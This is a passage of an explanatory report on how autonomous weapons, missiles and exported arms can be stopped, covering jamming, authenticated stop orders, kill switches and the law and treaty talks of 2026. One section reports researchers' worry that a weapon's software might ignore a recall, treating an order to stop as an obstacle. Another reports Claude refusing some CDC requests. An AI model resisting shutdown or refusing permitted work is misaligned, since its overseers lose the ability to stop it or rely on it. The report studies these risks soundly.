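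An area limit confines the drone's search to ground marked on a map. The Bakhmut drones apparently had one, because Kokhanovskyy said they would kill everything found "in this particular area". Such a limit does not protect anyone inside the area, including medics and soldiers trying to surrender. It also depends on accurate navigation. If satellite navigation is jammed and the drone's own estimate of its position drifts by 5 per cent of the distance flown, the boundary may be 200 metres out of place after four kilometres. An area limit would have made no difference in Zaporizhzhia, since the drone exploded close to where its operators had sent it.

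Most of these drones blow up on their target, so each can attack only once, and a useful limit on attacks has to cover the whole swarm. The rule that a swarm must pause after five attacks in thirty seconds requires a link between the drones so that they can share a count. Without a link, the only dependable limit is the number of drones launched, so Kokhanovskyy's ten drones could make at most ten attacks.

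That suggests a simple circuit breaker for weapons without a link. A commander could launch five drones, send a piloted drone to see what they hit, and launch five more only if the first five hit the right targets. The end of each batch triggers a pause, and a person must decide whether to resume. This slows the attack and lets the defenders deal with five drones at a time. The method also works only if someone can still see the target, which the jamming may prevent.

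A drone will stop flying when its battery runs out, even if everything else fails, but by then it may have done all the harm it could. It will also come down wherever it is, possibly with a live warhead. Some of the Russian drones sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza, and anyone who finds one has to treat it as a bomb.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed built-in rules for that situation. His weapon would disarm itself if civilians captured it and destroy itself if enemy soldiers did. But a damaged drone might not be able to tell a farmer from a soldier, and if it mistook the farmer for a soldier, it could kill the farmer by destroying itself. Disarming in every case would be safer for bystanders, although the enemy would then get the drone.

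### Halting a swarm

Drones that can communicate with one another can relay a stop order, so headquarters does not have to reach each one directly. Under the jamming described above, a drone has an 80 per cent chance of missing the order in any one second. If four neighbours have already stopped and are repeating the order, the drone gets five chances a second instead of one, and its chance of missing them all falls to 33 per cent. The neighbours' signals are also harder to jam because they come from close by. But relaying the order requires the drones to transmit, and the group over Zaporizhzhia avoided detection by transmitting nothing.

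If a stop order reaches only part of a swarm, the drones that miss it may attack targets that the others have abandoned. Musandu's design lets weapons pass tasks to one another, for instance when another has better ammunition for the job, so a drone that hasn't received the order may treat an abandoned target as an unfinished task. The stop order therefore has to cancel the task as well as halt the drone, and the cancellation has to reach every drone that the task reached.

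Relaying also spreads false orders. If any radio message that says "stop" can halt a drone, the enemy needs to reach only one drone and the others will pass the message on. So each drone has to authenticate an order, or check that it came from the commander. The commander can sign each order digitally with a secret key, and the drones can carry a matching public key that checks signatures but cannot produce them. Capturing a drone then doesn't help an enemy forge orders. If the whole swarm shared a single secret instead, an enemy could extract it from one captured drone and use it to forge orders to all of them. Investigators read the stored contents of the Russian minicomputers because they were unencrypted, and could have read a shared secret as easily.

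Each stop order needs a time or serial number as well as a signature, so that drones can reject a genuine order that the enemy has recorded and played back later. Permissions to continue and orders to restart need the same protection. These measures don't help if the enemy steals the commander's key.

Authentication also cannot ensure that a message arrives. In September 2020, an MQ-9A was rolling along a runway in Kuwait after landing when it lost its satellite link, began an uncontrolled turn to the left, and left the runway, suffering catastrophic damage. The interfering signal came from a crew in another friendly unit that had tried to launch a different aircraft on the same short-range frequency, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*. A signature check would let an aircraft ignore another crew's commands, but the aircraft would still need to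 receive commands from its own crew.

### Stopping in mid-air

Even a genuine order that arrives promptly can be dangerous to obey at once. A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs down, but a fixed-wing drone such as the Molniya has to keep moving to stay up. If the order cuts its motor, it will glide into whatever lies ahead. At 100 kilometres an hour it covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, which could take it from a field to a street. A drone that breaks off a steep dive close to the ground may hit the building next to its target. The accident in Zaporizhzhia shows that a drone can do serious harm without reaching its target.

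The controller of the Reaper in 2009 had a better option because he regained control and an empty mountain was within reach. A drone without a link would need stored instructions, such as a list of open places where it may crash, and enough battery to reach one. If designers also have the drone disarm its warhead before it comes down, people below are at risk from a falling machine rather than a bomb. A drone that is almost at its target may have no good option left, and designers have to decide beforehand whether it should complete the attack or turn away.

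### Could the software resist a stop order?

Some AI researchers worry that a learning system trained to achieve a goal might treat an order to stop as an obstacle. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call this the "stop button problem" and imagine a unit that ignores a recall because its objective is to defend at all costs. They offer no test in which a weapon did this. Investigators and developers say the drones in Ukraine match camera images against types of object they were trained to recognise. Those drones were out of control because nobody could send them an order. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* does not count the 2026 reports as cases of weapons adapting in combat. The concern would apply more directly to a weapon whose software plans its own actions and can affect how it handles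 orders. Designers could guard against it by putting the stop in a separate circuit that the software cannot change, as with the inhibit switch on an Aegis ship, which blocks a launch whatever the computer recommends.

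## Kill switches that an enemy or a supplier might use

A stop order makes a weapon safer only while the right people control the order. An enemy who steals the code, or a supplier who keeps a copy, can disarm the weapon's owner. Nuclear planners faced this problem decades before drone swarms became a concern. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed a way for governments to destroy their own missiles in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch.

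### Destroying a missile after launch

The technology already existed for test flights, in which a range safety officer can blow up a missile that goes off course. One officer destroyed the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger after the shuttle exploded, and another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile during a test. American missiles carrying nuclear warheads had no such mechanism. Yet in a 1971 agreement the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to destroy or make harmless any of its own nuclear weapons launched by accident or without authorisation.

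Frankel's system would work in five steps:

1. Radars near the missile fields, sensors at the silos and early-warning satellites detect the launch.
2. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether to abort it. At lower levels, different people operate the launch controls and the destruct controls.
3. A control centre sends a coded signal to the missile through satellites. The transmitter needs at most 12 watts, about as much as a light bulb.
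4. The missile or its warhead blows up, preferably high above the Earth.
5. The government tells the country in the missile's path where and when to look.

Simply disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the other country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. That country's radar could detect an ordinary explosion, but a government could fake one. So Frankel also considered setting off the warhead in space at very low power, because satellites could detect the X-rays, which would prove that the weapon was gone. A cruise missile could turn towards an ocean and climb to a height where others could watch it leave.

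### Keeping the destruct code secret

The destruct code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, one of about 4.3 billion possibilities, with a copy stored inside the missile. The missile would accept only a limited number of attempts. With 100 attempts, an enemy would have a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing one missile's code. With 100 attempts on each of 1,000 missiles with different codes, the chance of destroying at least one would be about 1 in 43,000.

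Theft is a bigger danger than guessing, so Frankel wanted to change the codes regularly. The missile field would generate a new code and encrypt it with a random key. The control centre would hold the only other copy of the key. Suppose the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The missile field compares them digit by digit, writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends 010011. The control centre repeats the comparison with the message and its key to recover 011010. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the code from the message, provided that nobody uses the key twice. If the key were reused, an eavesdropper who had stolen one old code could work out the key and read the next code.

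Frankel also suggested splitting each code among several centres. Suppose a spy has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any one centre's piece, and each centre has a 10 per cent chance of being out of contact when the government needs to stop a missile.

| Who holds the code | Chance that a spy gets it | Chance that the government cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| One centre holds all of it | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
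| Three centres, all needed | 0.01 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Three centres, any two needed | 0.7 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

Requiring any two of three centres to approve a shutdown makes both an unauthorised shutdown and a failure to send a real one less likely than with a single centre, as long as the centres fail independently. They would not be independent if one office issued all the codes, because a spy there could steal every piece at once.

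None of this reduces the risk to zero, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel's answer was a second "disable" code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism after a deliberate launch, so any destruct codes an enemy had stolen would be useless. Senior commanders would keep the disable codes so a unit that fired by mistake could not protect its missile from destruction.

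Frankel made an exception for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The destruct mechanism would stay active in that case because the warning might be false. But stolen codes would be most useful to an enemy if the attack was real, because the enemy could then destroy the retaliating missiles in flight.

Frankel does not discuss jamming. His missile stops only on command, so jamming alone could not disarm it, and the country in its path would have no reason to block the order to destroy it. But an enemy who had already stolen the destruct code might jam the disable code to keep the destruct mechanism working.

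### Why the idea found few takers

Frankel gave no total cost, but he expected most of it to come from satellites and changes to the warheads' re-entry vehicles. He suggested that the two superpowers share the satellites. Each side had an interest in the other having the system, since it might be the target if the other had an accident.

Frankel argued that post-launch destruction would make a threat to launch on warning more believable, because a president could fire and then use the missile's flight of about 20 minutes to check whether the attack was real. Critics could answer that a president might also fire as a bluff, intending to abort. Frankel replied that forty years of nuclear history hardly suggested such behaviour. But no president in those years had been able to take back a launch, so that history is weak evidence of what one would do with the option. The rival would also see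 the missiles coming and might respond before knowing whether they would be destroyed.

The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight, according to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were uncomfortable with the idea because the extra equipment would make the missiles more complicated and less reliable. He found no official American study of the idea in the archives he searched. No state is publicly known to have fitted remote destruct mechanisms to its operational nuclear missiles.

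### Locks that work before launch

The United States uses permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. War on the Rocks explains that they protect weapons in transit and storage against use by anyone who gets hold of them. The United States first installed them in the 1960s, on weapons it kept overseas.

An enemy could use a stolen destruct code from thousands of kilometres away, but a stolen unlocking code is useless without the weapon. That makes a lock much easier for a military to accept than a destruct mechanism. But a locked weapon stays locked if the code never arrives, so an enemy could try to kill the people who send it or cut their communications. Frankel therefore wrote that nothing an enemy could destroy should stand between the president and the unlocking codes.

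According to Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020), the American system sends those codes to the crews along with the launch order, and its designers meant it to "speedily enable, not block" a president's decision. The Arms Control Association notes that Air Force rules for nuclear software make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. Both descriptions can be true, because the safeguards obstruct anyone who lacks the codes, and a president's order supplies them. The locks therefore don't help if the president is acting on a false warning, and Frankel wanted to address that case.

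### Arms that fall into the wrong hands

In the summer of 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including tanks and helicopters. In response, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, proposed in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that tanks and missiles expire on a set date unless they receive a digitally signed renewal code, for example by satellite. This is a form of continue on permission with a very long timer. In Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons* (2014), he suggested renewing a tank's permission every six months or so, though he called himself a sceptic of kill switches.

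If tanks had needed a new code every six months, a captured tank would have kept running for three months on average. ISIS used its captured weapons against Kurdish forces at the Mosul Dam that summer. A weekly code would have stopped the tanks sooner, but it would also have disabled the Iraqi army's own tanks whenever they were out of contact for a week. The army would also have needed to know, in the confusion of a retreat, which vehicles it had lost.

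Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The country that bought the weapons could hold it, and use it only if they were stolen. The country that sold them could keep it, which would turn weapons "into a service rather than a product" and drive some buyers elsewhere. Or the UN Security Council could hold it. A veto would then usually block its use, though perhaps not against a group that every permanent member opposed, such as ISIS.

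He acknowledged that a switch might fail or an enemy might hack it. He also worried that governments would export more weapons if they believed they could disable them later, and that this would leave everyone worse off if the switches were easy to bypass.

Readers who commented on *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a blog post by the security expert Schneier, were harsher. One criticized a related idea, an anti-aircraft missile for Syrian rebels that would work only where satellite navigation placed it inside Syria. If the missile could not fire without a satellite signal, the Syrian government could disable it with a jammer costing a few hundred dollars. If it could, a thief could jam the signal and use it anywhere. Another reader preferred the existing practice of destroying equipment before the enemy captures it. That avoids the risk of hacking, but retreating soldiers need the time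 and discipline to do it, which they evidently lacked in Mosul.

### The F-35 and the switch nobody has found

In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. Breaking Defense reported that two allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering future fighter purchases. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) described a fear that a command was hidden somewhere in the aircraft's millions of lines of code.

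The Pentagon's F-35 office replied, "There is no kill switch." The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft remotely. Belgium's defence chief was more cautious, saying that his country had "no indication" that this was possible. All of them had reasons to defend an aircraft they were selling or had chosen to buy. But nobody has produced evidence of a switch, as The War Zone's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* noted at the time, and the burden of proof lies with those who say it exists.

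The same article sets out how Washington could disable a foreign fleet without one:

- *Spare parts and repairs.* Many electronic components come in sealed boxes that only designated facilities may open. Even the US armed forces struggle to get enough parts.
- *The logistics network.* An American-run computer system orders parts, plans maintenance and loads mission information onto each aircraft.
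- *Mission data.* Files describing enemy radars and air defences help the pilot to avoid detection. A centre in the United States prepares them for most foreign operators, and American policy bars those countries from running their own tests outside the continental United States.

Israel is the exception because it negotiated the right to install its own software, do its own heavy maintenance and operate outside the logistics network, though it still needs parts from abroad. The United States showed that it is willing to use its leverage in 2019, when it expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles. It also withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for.

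Cutting off support would not stop an F-35 that was about to bomb the wrong target, because the aircraft could keep flying on the parts and data it already had. Relying on the supplier's support therefore gives the supplier power over the buyer without making any single attack safer. It also gives an enemy a target, because a cyberattack on the shared network could affect many countries' aircraft at once.

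In OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025), the analyst Richard Aboulafia said the rumours of a kill switch probably reflected a lack of trust. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher quoted by TWZ, accepted that the dependence on the United States was real but thought it mattered less than it seemed, because a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions would be in trouble whatever fighter it flew.

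### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 raised the same fear about a company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The contract terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop either restriction and said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

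On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The fullest account of the evidence is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The department's case began with a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In court, the government added that Anthropic might do so if it felt someone was crossing its red lines, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him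 the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. A commander would then have needed the supplier's approval for any attack the restriction covered.

Anthropic answered that it could not interfere. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'", wrote Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). According to his court declaration, once the company has handed over the model, it cannot see what the department asks Claude, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before they use it.

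The department then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his declaration of 24 March he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings the government warned that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version, and said that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

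Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found it undisputed that the company had no access to deployed models, and concluded that the government had punished it for its public criticism. She wrote that the risk was not specific to Anthropic, because many suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to an update without detection. That reasoning helped Anthropic, but it also means that a commander who relies on any of those suppliers faces the same risk.

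The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority wrote that the department could reasonably fear that the company might "manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorised. They did not require proof of a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

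The two rulings therefore leave one designation struck down and the other in force, and the department can keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

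The evidence does not support the claim of a remote switch, and the government abandoned that claim. The concern about built-in restrictions has more substance, because a model can refuse a task without any action by the company. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign of malice. Such a refusal could be more dangerous in combat than in a laboratory. Testing can find many refusals in advance, but it may miss those that occur only in unusual situations.

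Thayer (2026), defending the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. But a contract restriction announced beforehand creates less uncertainty than a hidden switch would, because a commander can plan around it or buy from someone else. Switching suppliers still takes time, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

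### Who should hold the switch

Each possible holder protects against a different danger and creates a different way for the weapon to fail when its owner needs it.

| Holder | What it gains in safety | What it loses in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can stop one mistaken attack within seconds | One person's panic, error or capture can stop the weapon |
| Commander | Can halt a whole group, with information from several sources | One stolen code or forged order can disarm the group |
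| Head of government | Can stop a launch that a unit made without authority | The order may come too late, and codes for many weapons sit in few places |
| Ally | Can disable weapons that the owner has lost or is misusing | The owner's defence depends on another country's politics |
| Supplier | Knows the system's faults and can rule out uses it handles badly | A commercial or political dispute can weaken every customer's forces |

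Some of these holders would be too slow to stop certain weapons. Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant White's F/A-18 in under ten seconds, so only someone in direct contact with the battery could have saved the aircraft. A president might have time to decide whether to stop a nuclear missile in flight, if a command could still reach the missile. Allies and suppliers are better placed to deal with captured tanks, because those can stay dangerous for months.

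A military could also divide authority over a drone swarm, for example, by letting either the operator or the commander halt an attack but requiring both to agree before it resumes. That makes a mistaken attack easier to stop and a restart order harder to forge. But an enemy who captures the operator's controls can halt the swarm, and losing contact with either person prevents a restart. A commander might accept these risks for drones that can circle and wait, but Strategic Air Command judged even a small chance of an enemy-ordered halt too high for a nuclear deterrent.

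## Rules that require a weapon to be stoppable

Since 2012 governments have written several texts on stopping autonomous weapons, including a Pentagon directive, an international declaration, a bill in the US Senate and a draft from talks in Geneva. All of them call for weapons that people can switch off or that can stop themselves. They differ on whether this is required or only recommended, and on what should happen when an order to stop cannot get through.

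Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search for rocket launchers in an area four kilometres by four that includes part of a small town. The commander has set a thirty-minute limit. The munition normally sends pictures back and waits for an operator to approve a target, but its software can also attack without approval. After ten minutes a jammer cuts the link, so nobody can see the pictures or send an order. Five minutes later the camera picks up a lorry carrying drainpipes, and the software classifies it as a rocket launcher. Which of the texts would require the munition to hold fire?

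### The Pentagon's directive

The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, number 3000.09, dates from November 2012. The Pentagon replaced the first version in January 2023. Three of its requirements concern stopping:

- *Limits.* A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the 2023 version added the area.
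- *Deactivation.* The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.
- *Lost contact.* A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and attack new targets by itself when its link fails.

The rule on lost contact does not apply to the jammed munition, because it covers only semi-autonomous weapons. The munition's software can attack without approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The lorry is inside the square and the thirty minutes are not up, so nothing in the directive requires the munition to break off. It has to stop when the time runs out, because it cannot receive more input. The same munition without the autonomous mode would have had to leave the lorry alone from the moment the link failed.

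The procedures for deactivation don't help either. The operator may know exactly which button to press, but the order will not arrive.

For autonomous weapons, the directive relies on senior officials to catch such problems beforehand. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive all of this review except the legal part. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Reviewers might well ask what the munition does when jammed, and could demand a stricter setting than the directive requires. They could also decide that a weapon meant for use under heavy jamming needs to keep attacking.

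The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating it has passed, but it is unclear whether anything changed. The 2023 version is still the one to use.

### Promises to keep military AI governable

On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles that cover military AI in general. One is that systems should be "governable", which commits the Pentagon to building in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

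In 2023 the United States began promoting the idea to other countries through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, but it says that states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China.

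Attacking a lorry full of drainpipes is surely unintended behaviour, but if the radio link is down, nobody can see the attack begin or deactivate the munition. Neither text addresses lost contact, so a manufacturer could claim to have met both with an off switch that works only while the link is up.

### A bill that would make the munition hold fire

In June 2026, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697). Much of the bill would turn the directive's wording into law, but its rules on stopping a weapon are stricter in three places.

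The first is lost contact. The bill extends the directive's rule to autonomous weapons, so the munition could not attack the lorry. The rule covers individual targets, specific groups and general classes of target that no authorised operator has previously selected. Nobody selected this lorry, and the rule covers individual targets separately, so an army lawyer would have a weak argument that selecting the class "rocket launchers" before launch was enough.

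The rule blocks new targets but does not cancel those already approved. If the operator had approved an attack on a real launcher just before the jamming began, and a school bus then pulled up beside it, the munition could still attack the launcher. The bill does require a commander's review before any action likely to cause excessive harm to bystanders, but this would help only if the software recognised the bus and predicted such harm.

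The bill's second change would require that operators be able to terminate and disable all of a weapon's functions, whereas the directive requires procedures for deactivating "system functions". The bill would rule out a control that stopped the attack but left the weapon searching for its next target.

The third is the restart rule. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish within its limits may continue once an operator has given it more input. Under the bill, it must end the attack until an operator and a commander have assessed what went wrong and recommended changes. None of the other texts has a restart rule this demanding. It amounts to an inspection before the next flight for a drone that has flown home, but it is close to a permanent stop for the jammed munition, whose battery will run out before the assessment can reach it.

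The bill does not specify what the munition should do in the meantime. A munition could circle above the town with a live warhead until it fell and still comply. Exploding in the air or diving into an empty field might be safer, depending on what lies below.

#### Who would be exempt

The stopping rules would not apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. They would also exempt defences against incoming rockets, shells and missiles when there is no time for a person to authorise each shot, but only if death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, so someone could argue that such harm is foreseeable whenever friendly aircraft are nearby.

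The same exception lists "unmanned aircraft systems" next to defences against missiles. As written, it exempts the drones themselves, though the drafters presumably meant defences against drones. An interceptor drone might be exempt, but the munition over the town probably would not be, because it is searching for launchers rather than intercepting anything, and the launchers have crews whose deaths are foreseeable.

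The bill has no counterpart to the Deputy Secretary's waiver. It would also apply the 2020 principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so that the Pentagon could not loosen the law by revising them. If the defence secretary could not certify that a weapon in use complied, the armed forces would have to stop using it at once. Yet the bill also calls for the justification, if any, for using such weapons while the Pentagon fixes them, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to stop at once.

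The bill is not yet law. The Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. If it becomes law, it would take effect 180 days later.

### What happened to the stop clause in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. The treaty has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draw up "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

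The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, says that states should ensure that people can deactivate lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

The word "should" makes this clause a recommendation, and "and/or" lets a state apply only one half of it. A drone with no antenna, like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, would comply if it carried a timer that destroyed it after half an hour. A drone with a stop button and no timer would also comply, at least until someone jammed its radio. The munition over the town could comply either way and still hit the lorry fifteen minutes before such a timer would have run out.

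Other measures in the same draft come closer to preventing the attack. Under these measures, states should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of a weapon's autonomous attacks, and restrict its use to military objects within a defined perimeter. But the software has wrongly classified a lorry full of drainpipes as a military object. The cap on the number of attacks is the closest thing in any of these texts to a circuit breaker, though it is a fixed total for one weapon and does not respond to how a battle is going.

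#### Arguments over control

The experts met twice more in 2026, and much of the argument was over the term "human control". In March the United States rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a newsletter from a peace organisation that wants a ban. Many delegations thought the American phrase too weak. Good faith is a state of mind, and an operator can have it without being able to stop the weapon.

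By 3 September the draft referred to control and human judgement. A delegate from Nottingham University pointed out that the word "human" no longer appeared before "control", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of that day's meeting. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, was more worried that states could now read the measures for keeping control as "an optional menu". Sri Lanka objected to a new phrase, "as feasible", in the paragraph on exercising human judgement. Its delegate said the phrase could turn a legal duty into an operational preference and excuse unmonitored attacks on the grounds that monitoring was not feasible in heavy fighting.

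A jammed link is an obvious case for that excuse. An army could say that supervising the munition was not feasible after the tenth minute, even though it had chosen a weapon that would keep attacking unsupervised.

Russia and the United States both sought changes that day. The Russian delegate wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", which he called a matter of style. He also asked for wording from 2019 that would have states consider the risk of losing control of a weapon. The American delegate objected to the part of the paragraph on legal reviews that dealt with changes to existing weapons. Such changes can affect whether a weapon can be stopped, because a software update can alter what a drone does when its link fails.

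#### Did the clause survive?

The group officially adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September, but the delegates had stopped the clock, and according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch also says that the United States, Russia and others weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

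Whether the deactivation clause survived is uncertain. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the losses. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair introduced a revised draft on 3 September, he announced that he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. He also described several edits to the control measures but did not mention dropping the deactivation clause.

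This is only weak evidence of survival, because the chair was describing his main changes and delegations were due to go over the control measures again that night in an informal meeting. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought "many partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

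Even if the clause survived, it creates no duty for the munition's owner. According to the United Nations, Turkey said for the record before the report was adopted that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant direct human control. Turkey also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. The chair presented the elements as material for future negotiation, so Turkey's reading of their legal force seems correct.

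The report does settle that the munition belongs in the discussion. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report's description of such a weapon as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An army therefore could not exclude the munition by promising to use it only with an operator's approval. But the description might not apply if the operators had chosen one particular formation of launchers for it to attack.

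### Two more years

The next decision fell to a review conference of all the convention's members in November. It was due to end on the 20th (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026), but negotiators argued over a few words until after four the next morning (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

The members agreed that a group of experts will spend two years developing an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding text was "still open". The members could also finish in 2028 with a set of recommendations.

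Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start treaty negotiations failed.

The main participants want quite different things:

- *The United States* opposed the push for binding rules. In the expert group it also objected to "human control", and to "must" in some places where it saw no existing obligation.
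- *Russia* sees no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form it takes. A state could then decide that setting a timer before launch is control enough.
- *The Red Cross* wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The munition hunts vehicles, so it might escape the ban on targeting people. Whether it is too unpredictable would depend on how often it takes drainpipes for rockets.
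- *Stop Killer Robots* also wants to ban weapons that target people. It would make every essential control measure an obligation, and prohibit any weapon that cannot be used in line with those measures. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, it asked the group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations", so that the safeguards listed after them could become legal obligations themselves.

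The Red Cross can cite an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, where 163 states backed a call for negotiations. The vote put pressure on the objectors but did not bind them. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave some of the main producers of these weapons free to build them without an off switch.

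### Who would have to stop

The table sets out what each text would mean for the munition after the jammer cuts its link.

| Text | Legal force | May it attack a target it finds after losing contact? | What would stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the US armed forces until the Pentagon changes it | Yes, as an approved autonomous weapon; no, if it were semi-autonomous | Reaching its limit on time or area |
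| "Governable" principle (2020) | Pentagon policy | Not addressed | A deactivation order, if one can reach it |
| Political Declaration (2023) | None | Not addressed | The same |
| U.S. Senate bill (2026) | None unless enacted | No | The loss of contact itself |
| GGE on LAWS draft (2025) | None | Not addressed directly | A deactivation order or a built-in mechanism, as the state prefers |

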